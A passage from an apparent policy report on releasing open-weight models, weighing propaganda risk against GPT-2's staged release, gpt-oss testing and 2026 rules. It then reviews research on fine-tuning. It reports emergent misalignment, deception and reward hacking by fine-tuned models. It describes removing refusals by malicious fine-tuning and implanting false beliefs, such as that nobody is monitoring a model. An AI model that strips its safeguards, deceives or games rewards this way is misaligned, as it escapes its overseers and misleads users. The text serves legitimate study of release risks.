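In OpenAI's biological-risk test of gpt-oss-120b, two models that were already public, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed comparably, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. OpenAI could fairly argue that its model added little, and the next developer could then make the same argument by pointing to gpt-oss-120b. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open releases only against earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 warns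 of a "boiling frog" problem, in which risk builds up gradually, and recommends first setting a level of risk that society will tolerate and then judging releases against it.

Supporters can accept a fixed level without giving up marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines as well as with the present, so an analyst could compare each release with, say, 2022, before there were capable open chatbots. This would show the accumulated change since then, which a comparison with last month's models would miss.

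Advocates of open release can also argue that if propagandists lack readers rather than text, each new open model adds less harm than the one before, and the total levels off. This argument works well for short posts and fake news articles, but less well for personal chatbots, and it doesn't carry over to weapons.

The 2025 report notes that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve. AI Frontiers similarly spreads responsibility across everyone between a model and a victim, including the platforms that moderate posts. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on how well such measures, including media literacy lessons and labels for synthetic content, work against AI, and described known spending on them as small compared with investment in AI. A developer that cites society's defences to justify a release is therefore relying on measures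 that nobody has tested properly.

Finally, supporters can cite the collective action problem, because one developer can't stop the accumulation by holding back. That partly excuses the individual developer, but it is a better argument for rules that bind all developers than for publishing the next model.

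## The case for releasing in stages and with conditions

Supporters of staged or conditional release start by asking what a model must pass before its developer may publish it, a question that anyone writing rules for all developers would have to answer. They want developers to begin with a limited release, observe the results, and publish the rest only if those results are good enough. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tying each decision to "concrete, testable safety criteria". A supporter of this view can agree with Seger and colleagues about one model and with Kapoor and colleagues about another.

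### GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a version with 124 million weights, about 8 percent of the full model's size. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could build such a model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

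In May OpenAI decided to publish larger versions one at a time, pausing to assess each, while sharing the largest ones privately with selected partners.

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version published | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found text from the different versions. OpenAI cited the scores in November, so it didn't have all of them when it made the earlier decisions. In May it reasoned that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and that many others could already train a model as good. It also published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model size and settings, so that researchers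 could practise telling machine writing from human writing.

By August OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, and Middlebury studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked on fine-tuned versions. In one group of Cornell's readers, 72 percent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72 percent reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. When OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million version, it said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

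In November OpenAI published the full model. It said it was more inclined to release because the credibility score had risen only 0.19 points from the previous version. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it. Other developers had already released larger models. OpenAI also thought publishing the weights would help people detect GPT-2's output, and it wanted to give later developers a complete example of a staged release.

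### What the nine months achieved

The delay produced some useful knowledge. In February the digital rights group EFF had complained that hinting at dangers without evidence was risky. By November OpenAI had measurements of how credible people found the model's text, Middlebury's evidence that extremists could fine-tune the model, and a detector to publish with the weights. MIT Technology Review reported that the partners had quantified previously speculative threats. OpenAI had also drafted a legal agreement for sharing unreleased models, which others could reuse. Several organisations copied OpenAI's approach, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with their fake-news generator Grover.

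The delay did much less to keep the technology out of circulation. Between February and August, OpenAI spoke with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent Brown University graduates, published their own full-size model, with 1.5 billion weights, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. A propagandist could have had a model of that size about eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own.

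OpenAI also published without meeting its own standard for detection. In August it had said a detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate to be useful. The detector it released in November caught about 95 percent of GPT-2's text, which OpenAI said was not accurate enough to use alone.

In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan, but it set no threshold for either, so it is hard to name a result that would have stopped the release. Middlebury then found that GPT-2 could write extremist propaganda, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The lack of visible misuse was also weak evidence that none had occurred, because OpenAI couldn't watch what people did with downloaded copies.

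The 0.19-point rise in credibility scores looks small partly because OpenAI compared the full model with one it had published three months earlier. Measured from the May version, the rise is 0.84 points. Critics of marginal risk warn that many small increases can add up across an industry, and the same thing happened within OpenAI's own release plan.

OpenAI's caution probably did little harm, since researchers who wanted the full model waited nine months or used Gokaslan and Cohen's version. But OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages without conditions, which most later proposals try to add.

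### Gated downloads and licences

Solaiman worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI before she set out her six levels of release. She treats how people access a model and who gets access as separate decisions, so a developer can restrict either a hosted model or a download to approved people. This restriction, called gating, works fairly well for hosted models because the developer can revoke an account.

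Solaiman considers gated downloads an unreliable technical barrier, because approved users can share their logins or send the weights to somebody else. Meta's LLaMA leaked this way. Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, also leaked in 2022. The company first offered a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman still thinks gates have some value because they make sharing harder. They keep out casual users better than organised ones, since a covert operator needs only one approved person to pass on a copy.

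A developer can shut off access to a model it hosts, as Meta did with the public demonstration of Galactica, its language model for scientific writing. Meta took the demonstration down within three days of launching it in November 2022, after users pointed out risks that included generating disinformation. But Meta had also published the model's weights, and taking down the demonstration did not remove existing copies.

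A licence is a lighter restriction. Under a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, anyone may download the model but must agree not to use it in certain ways. BigScience, a group of more than 1,000 researchers, attached one to its open language model BLOOM in 2022. The licence forbids using the model to spread verifiably false information in order to harm others, or publishing its output without disclosing that a machine wrote it. A covert influence operation would usually break both terms.

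To enforce a licence's conditions, the model's owner has to notice the violation, work out who committed it and pay for a lawsuit. An operation that hides its sponsor prevents the second step, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to appear in court. A licence is more likely to influence an advertising agency with lawyers and a reputation, or to give a hosting company grounds for dropping a customer.

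### Testing the worst version of a model

Developers have often assessed an open-weight model by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. This tests only the published version, and anyone who means harm can retrain the model before using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore says that open-weight models need testing beyond the methods developers use for closed ones.

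OpenAI tried such a test before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described how they trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

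They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained it further in biology, including practice at searching the web, and separately in hacking, using puzzles from security competitions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with two baselines. One was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The other was a group of open-weight models that attackers could already download: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

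On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. The hacking training barely helped, because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of software tools. On the hardest tests, which simulated whole computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the original model would add only a small risk, and their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

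This kind of test has a large advantage over counting refusals. If even the worst version of a model falls below the level that worries its developer, the developer can publish the model without having to make its safeguards survive retraining.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But an attacker with more training data or better supporting software might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The estimate also becomes outdated as attackers find better ways to use the same weights. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

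### The missing test for propaganda

The gpt-oss study tested biology and cybersecurity. It did not test persuasion, propaganda or misinformation.

Wallace and colleagues studied two of the three risks that OpenAI tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe harms. They left out the third, AI that improves itself, because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the list four months before it released gpt-oss, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse of its products.

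These measures make sense for ChatGPT but do little for a model that people can retrain and run privately. They replaced OpenAI's testing for persuasion, yet they hardly applied to gpt-oss, the next language model it released openly. When Fortune (2025) reported on the change, Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion partly as a matter for society and regulators.

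A company that wants to concentrate on catastrophes could reasonably leave propaganda out of the risks it tracks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propaganda is much older than 2021, it usually works slowly, and opponents can answer it.

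But lesser harms can still matter to a release decision, and in 2019 OpenAI arranged for somebody to examine them. GPT-2's examination was more relevant to propaganda than Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss, although gpt-oss writes far better.

A developer could adapt the malicious fine-tuning method to propaganda. It could hire political consultants to help train the new model to be as persuasive as possible, and do the same with the best open model already available. It would then show text from each model, and text written by people, to separate groups of randomly chosen readers and measure how far each group's opinions moved. The difference between the two models' results would be an estimate of what the release adds. Such a study would be slower than an automated biology test, and the researchers would have to correct any false beliefs they created. The developer would also need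 to decide beforehand how large a difference should stop the release.

Some developers regard persuasion as a possible reason to withhold weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, adopts "red lines" for dangers that include large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. It sorts models into three zones. Developers publish green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. Under the framework, a model should also count as dangerous at a lower level of ability if its developer plans to publish the weights, because many of the usual safeguards won't apply after release.

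Under this framework, the threshold depends on how much harm a society can absorb as well as on what the model can do. The same model might be safe to release in a country with trusted news outlets and unsafe in one without them. That seems right for propaganda, but it is hard for a developer to apply, since anyone in either country can download the file. The framework also relies on an overall judgement rather than a numerical formula, which leaves a company with a commercial interest in publishing plenty of room to rate its model green.

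Concordia AI and Z.AI cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access and opened its API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The choice of security partners suggests that Z.AI was worried mainly about hacking.

### The rules in December 2026

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and prepare to act if the risks grew. This position was close to the middle view, but the NTIA wanted the government to monitor the whole field while developers kept publishing weights.

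The Trump administration has favoured openness more strongly. In January 2025 it revoked the executive order behind the NTIA report. That July, its *America's AI Action Plan* encouraged developers to release open models and told the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. The voluntary safety review that MacCarthy criticised in 2026 apparently doesn't cover open-weight models.

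California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The law concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by AI and loss of control over a model, and it does not cover ordinary propaganda.

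The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open-source models. Someone who publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence can skip much of the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

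Of all these rules, the EU's come closest to addressing misinformation. The code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act names harmful manipulation, which includes distorting the beliefs of large populations, as a systemic risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit this code and California's law. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework a year earlier, but this one, written for regulators, lists harmful manipulation beside cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control. If OpenAI publishes another open-weight model above the EU's threshold, it should find it harder to leave manipulation untested.

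A separate part of the AI Act covers machine-written text and does not exempt open-source systems. Providers must make their systems' output detectable as artificial. People who publish such text to inform the public must disclose that a machine wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Like BLOOM's licence, the disclosure rule in practice binds only publishers who are willing to be identified.

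China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

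The exemption would leave existing copies of Kimi and DeepSeek available, but the Chinese government could gain some say over their successors. It seems concerned with which technology leaves the country. China's 2023 rules against false content apply to AI services offered to the public in China and don't restrict what a person abroad writes with downloaded weights.

None of these governments bases permission to publish weights on whether a model can write misinformation. The EU's duty to assess manipulation could lead a developer to hold back a model, but only if the model is large and the assessment finds a risk the developer can't reduce.

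### What a delay can do about propaganda

A delay helps only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model. OpenAI had about six months in 2019. In 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at most twelve days after first offering it as a hosted model. Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a model's effects on society generally takes several weeks, and sometimes years, so a twelve-day stage leaves time for little beyond tests the developer has already prepared.

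The developer and its partners also need something useful to do during the delay. For hacking, the obvious task is to repair flaws in important software before the weights are public. For propaganda, the nearest equivalent in 2019 was to build a detector, but OpenAI found that detectors became less accurate once somebody fine-tuned the model. Propagandists who fine-tuned a model would therefore be among the hardest to catch.

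Most open-weight models already have an accidental stage before release. They trail the best hosted models by three or four months, so researchers have about that long to study a hosted model of similar ability before anyone can download one. Researchers could use the time to run persuasion experiments and give the results to open-weight developers who are still deciding about release. Doing so would require no new law and no delay by the developers.

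Conditions also don't stop a covert operator from choosing a model whose developer did no review. Since adequate models are already available, a fair test will probably show that most new releases add little to the risk of propaganda, and under the middle view, developers should then publish them. The only exception would be a new model that proved much more persuasive than every earlier open one. That could happen, but a developer that tests only for biology and hacking risks wouldn't find out before publishing the weights.

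## How training on chosen documents changes what a model writes

A developer that tests an open model before release needs to know how much better at producing propaganda someone could make it afterwards. Testing the original model with its refusals removed should reveal most of the danger if fine-tuning only redirects abilities the model already has, but will miss some of it if fine-tuning adds new ones. The evidence so far mostly suggests that fine-tuning redirects existing abilities, though a few results suggest that it can add to them.

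### What the training measures

Fine-tuning on documents uses the same measure of error as pretraining. At each position in the corpus, the computer looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and takes −log *p*. The loss is the average of these numbers over all *N* tokens:

*loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(next token | preceding text)*

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 0 bits for a token to which the model assigned a probability of 100 percent, 1 bit for a token at 50 percent, and 6.6 bits for a token at 1 percent. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. When the corpus consists of questions and answers, researchers often count only the tokens in the answers, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

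A little algebra shows what lowering this average achieves. Let *q(x)* be how often the corpus's authors continue a given text with token *x*, and *p(x)* the model's probability for that token. Over many examples, the average loss at that point in the text is

*−Σ q(x) log p(x) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]*

The two sides are equal because log (*q*/*p*) is log *q* minus log *p*, so the *q* log *q* terms on the right cancel. The term −Σ *q* log *q* is the corpus's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its text is, and training the model can't change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the corpus to the model, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the corpus's exactly and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the loss only by making the model's writing more like the corpus.

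Suppose posters on a moon-hoax forum continue "The landing was" with "faked" 80 percent of the time and "real" 20 percent. The entropy is 0.72 bits. A model that gives "faked" 10 percent and "real" 90 percent has a loss of 2.69 bits, of which 1.97 are divergence. Matching the posters' percentages would lower the loss to 0.72 bits. A model that gave "real" 99.9 percent would have a loss of about 8 bits, so on this corpus greater confidence in the truth increases the loss.

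The formula contains no term for truth. Training on an accurate encyclopedia makes true sentences more probable by exactly the same arithmetic.

### Which author the model imitates

A forum post claiming that the moon landings were faked is mostly ordinary English. Its grammar, stock phrases such as "on the other hand" and basic facts about rockets resemble millions of pages from pretraining, so the model already predicts most of its tokens well. Training raises each token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.02 for a word at 98 percent and 0.99 for "faked" at 1 percent. Training therefore mostly changes how the model predicts the words that set the forum apart from the rest of the web.

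Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen collections of documents, and the share of coherent answers fell in all eight. The average drop ranged from 0.1 percentage points in one model to 26.5 in another.

One useful simplification treats a pretrained model as a blend of many kinds of author. The probability of a piece of text is then

*p(text) = Σ (share of author k) × (probability that author k writes it)*

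The table applies this formula to the word "faked", using invented numbers and only three kinds of author.

| Kind of author | Chance of writing "faked" | Share before fine-tuning | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 0.1% | 80% | 8% |
| Textbook writers | 0.1% | 18% | 2% |
| Hoax believers | 45% | 2% | 90% |
| The whole blend | | 1.0% | 40.5% |

Training on chosen documents changes only how often the model imitates each group of writers. The model could already imitate believers, and its imitations of them stay the same, but before this training it rarely produced them unprompted.

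A few posts can shift the blend. If a believer is eight times as likely as anyone else to write each post, three posts multiply the odds of a believer by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. Odds of 2 to 98 (2 percent) then become about 10 to 1 (91 percent). This is roughly how a few pasted tweets could set GPT-3's voice in McGuffie and Newhouse's tests. Fine-tuning makes such a shift permanent, so believers are in the majority at the start of every conversation.

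The blend also predicts changes on subjects that the corpus never mentions. Suppose that when vaccines come up, believers express distrust of them half the time and other authors 1 percent of the time. The model would express distrust in 2 percent of its answers about vaccines before fine-tuning and 45 percent afterwards, even if nobody on the forum had ever discussed them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. One of the 2.1 million features they extracted from GPT-4o responded most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. When they increased its activity, GPT-4o gave malicious answers without any fine-tuning. Suppressing it in models that had become malicious through fine-tuning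 made them better behaved. The researchers suggest that a model learns many such personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever of them makes the new texts more probable. If so, removing certain texts before pretraining might leave fewer such personas to strengthen.

### Training a small part of the model

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the computer has to keep running averages for each one in memory during training. Most people avoid this memory use with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

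A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Take a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA replaces it with

*W + BA*

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is as large as *W*, but the computer trains only the numbers in *A* and *B*. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, a pair like this has *r(n_in + n_out)* trained numbers, where *r* is the rank, here 8. That gives 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39 percent of the original. The price of this economy is that the addition can change the layer's output along only eight directions.

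*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that it could fine-tune GPT-3 by training one ten-thousandth as many numbers as full fine-tuning, using a third of the memory. Memory falls less because the computer still has to hold the frozen weights. On the models tested, LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning or better. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that models trained with LoRA forget less of what they learned earlier, and that the two methods change the weights in quite different ways.

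LoRA reduces the computing a propagandist needs for fine-tuning. It also removes the difficulty that McGuffie and Newhouse had in switching GPT-2 between ideologies, because the propagandist can keep one large model and swap several small additions to it as needed.

Although LoRA makes only a small change to a model, it can store new information as well as redirect the model. Most of the research on implanting false facts uses LoRA to teach models about events that never happened. Researchers have also produced broad changes in behaviour with rank-1 additions, which act along a single direction, and this fits the idea that training can strengthen something already present in the model.

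### Style, passages, viewpoints and claims

When somebody reports that a model has "learned" a propaganda corpus, they may mean several different things.

| Change in the model | Example after training on a moon-hoax forum | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| It copies the style | A cake recipe comes out in the forum's sneering tone | Ask about unrelated subjects |
| It repeats passages | An answer contains a forum post word for word | Search the corpus for long matches |
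| It adopts the viewpoint | An answer treats photographs from Mars as suspect, though no poster mentioned Mars | Ask about related subjects outside the corpus |
| It states false claims consistently | The plan for a museum exhibit assumes that nobody landed | Ask indirectly, then argue back |

Training on chosen documents can change a model's style while leaving its general outlook mostly the same. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on web pages about villains and domination. The models' answers often came to resemble web pages but seldom became malicious.

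The training objective leads a model to repeat the posts it was trained on. Almost every long passage in a small corpus occurs only once, so the next token after it is always the same, and the model can keep lowering its loss, almost to zero, by memorising the posts. Researchers can detect this by measuring the loss on posts that they kept out of training. If that loss rises while the training loss still falls, the model is memorising the posts rather than learning how the posters write. Memorised text is of little use for a covert operation, since investigators already look for accounts that post identical text.

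*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political shift weakened as questions moved further from the subjects of those conversations, but it still affected a task that tested for gender bias. If a model were simply a blend of authors, we would expect a broad shift that did not weaken with distance. Fine-tuning seems to change something specific to the subject as well as the model's general voice.

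### How firmly a model holds an implanted falsehood

Safety researchers have studied training on false claims more carefully than training on styles or viewpoints, because a model that is wrong about something can be useful to them. They might replace its knowledge of dangerous biology with errors, or teach it the false claim that nobody is monitoring it and see how it behaves. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news stories, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers train another model on them. Anthropic also uses the technique to teach Claude to behave as the company wants.

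In April 2025 Wang, Griffin and colleagues reported, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, that they could make a model believe all but the most implausible claims. They say a model believes a claim when it consistently behaves as if the claim were true. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity follows an inverse-cube law instead of an inverse-square law, and the model then used the false law to solve physics problems. But when they showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was right, it picked the true one.

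Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined such beliefs in more depth in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were absurd, some were subtle technical errors, and others concerned recent events from before or after the model's training data ended. For comparison, they also tried to produce each belief in two other ways: by writing a careful prompt, and by directly editing the weights associated with the fact.

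Both prompting and document training affected tasks that involved a claim only indirectly. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model trained on this claim would use the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven, and the error also affected its answers to questions about a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct editing mostly did not affect such tasks.

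Prompting and document training differed much more when the models were challenged. When Slocum and colleagues told models that their training had included something false and asked what they really believed, the document-trained models barely changed their answers, while the prompted ones often gave up the claim. The results were similar when a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Sometimes the document-trained model tried to persuade its opponent by citing details from the fabricated documents. In a separate experiment with six claims and a reasoning model, letting the model think for longer made almost no difference.

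Slocum and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a smaller model's internal activity. The strictest classifier identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before that point.

A false report of a bribe last month resembles the claims that the classifiers missed, because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts it. The claim that the moon landing was faked is harder to implant firmly, because the earlier training data included thousands of accounts of the landing. *Shallow Beliefs*, by Jose and Stastny (2026), reports the same pattern for behaviour. Training on documents steered models predictably when it created new associations, but was less effective at overriding old ones.

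Most of these experiments required training a new model for each falsehood. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a single model that would treat any claim in its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about thousands of invented facts, then put new ones in its prompt. They counted an answer only if it relied on the claim without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 percent of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65 percent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 percent. The model had apparently learned to treat claims in the prompt as true in general, which looks more like redirection than new knowledge. It still abandoned claims more easily under pressure than models trained on one claim.

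Researchers disagree about the side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found no measurable loss on three tests of general ability, but models trained on a single falsehood became worse at telling real things from invented ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites work in which document training damaged capabilities. The side effects may also depend on the model's size. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion weights also changed beliefs that should have stayed fixed. A model with 8 billion weights mostly kept those beliefs, though it didn't always extend the implanted claim to related subjects.

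A propagandist who wants a fake article doesn't need to train a model on chosen documents, because a compliant model will write one on request. A model that sticks to its claims when challenged is useful mainly in long conversations, where a reader may object several times.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training documents. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

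Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not produce the effect. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Removing safety training beforehand made little difference, so the fine-tuning had done more than weaken the model's refusals.

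Training on chosen documents can also make a model less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

One explanation is that a model blends the many authors it learned from. A person who gives dangerous car advice on purpose probably has other bad habits, so training that makes this character more prominent also brings out those habits. Vetter and colleagues found similar persona features in four open-weight models. In one model, strengthening one of these features without any malicious training produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes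 Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict how misaligned a model's answers would be from its internal activity before the narrow training began. Both results suggest that the tendency toward misaligned answers existed before the fine-tuning.

Other explanations remain possible. Some researchers attribute the effect to the intentions that the training examples imply, others to the training process itself. Models can also learn a behaviour from descriptions of it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behaviour, but training on them could make it more or less common.

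The effect is also less uniform than the early results suggested. Domingues and colleagues measured how much of the available room for getting worse each model used up, averaged over eight kinds of bad behaviour:

*shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)*

Ministral-3-14B had a shift of 0.565, Llama 3.3 70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. The shift had no clear relation to model size. The Qwen model may have shifted so little because LoRA reached only part of its unusual design. Some of Ministral's apparent misalignment may be a loss of competence, since its scores on ordinary tests fell by almost seven points. Deception, which is relevant to misinformation, rose more than any other behaviour on nine of the thirteen collections, although the models had deceived fairly often before training.

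Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but doubted how robust it is. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had found that training on little more than a hundred examples of good code almost eliminated it. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly quick recovery in their own model, but that recovery largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers equally long.

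For propaganda, the most important qualification is that human-written training texts produced less misalignment than machine-written ones. When Vetter and colleagues used human-written web pages, at most 4.6 percent of answers were misaligned, and in that case a third of the answers were incoherent. When a language model turned the same material into questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4 percent, with most answers still coherent. Training on propaganda taken from the web may therefore change a model's tone and opinions without making it malicious in general. Nobody yet knows whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing caused the higher rate.

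### What would show that fine-tuning adds ability

These experiments mostly tested whether a model's behaviour changed, and seldom whether the original model could have done the same thing on request. To test that, researchers would remove the refusals from both the original and the fine-tuned model, so that they didn't mistake greater willingness for greater skill. They would give the original the best prompt they could write, including samples from the corpus. Then they would compare the two models on an outcome that matters to a propagandist, such as how much an article changes readers' opinions.

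Each model should write many drafts. Suppose the original produces a usable article once in 50 attempts and the fine-tuned model once in two. In 100 attempts, the original still has an 87 percent chance of producing at least one usable article, because 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87. Training would have made usable articles more common without making a new kind of article possible. This could still matter a great deal to the operator, because under Goldstein and colleagues' formula, a 25-fold rise in the share of usable drafts cuts the checking cost per usable article to a twenty-fifth.

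If the fine-tuned model's articles changed readers' views more than the best of a hundred drafts from the original model, that would be evidence that fine-tuning had added ability. The advantage should also appear on subjects the training documents don't cover. Otherwise the model may only have learned names and events that an operator could have put in the prompt.

Slocum and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models kept to a claim more firmly than their prompted models did. This is the best candidate so far for a real gain from fine-tuning, but a model can keep to a claim without persuading anyone. In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra hacking training, which barely improved its results.

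The training objective gives some reason to expect a limit on how persuasive a fine-tuned model becomes. The loss is lowest when the model writes like the people who wrote its training documents, so training doesn't push it to become more persuasive than they are. Training could still improve a weak model a lot if the documents came from brilliant propagandists, or make a strong model less persuasive if they came from an ordinary conspiracy forum. The limit wouldn't apply to a model trained with rewards for changing readers' minds, because that objective measures persuasion directly.

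## Experiments with extremist, partisan and conspiracy texts

Most of the experiments on false facts and bad advice used training texts that researchers or language models wrote for the purpose. Fewer studies used real material, such as terrorist manifestos, partisan news and abusive message boards. Most of these studies tested models from 2022 or earlier, which any leading open-weight model now easily outperforms. They leave little doubt that a model can imitate a movement's prose, but few of them measured how the imitation affects readers, and they don't settle how much of the imitation requires fine-tuning.

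### Four extremist versions of GPT-2

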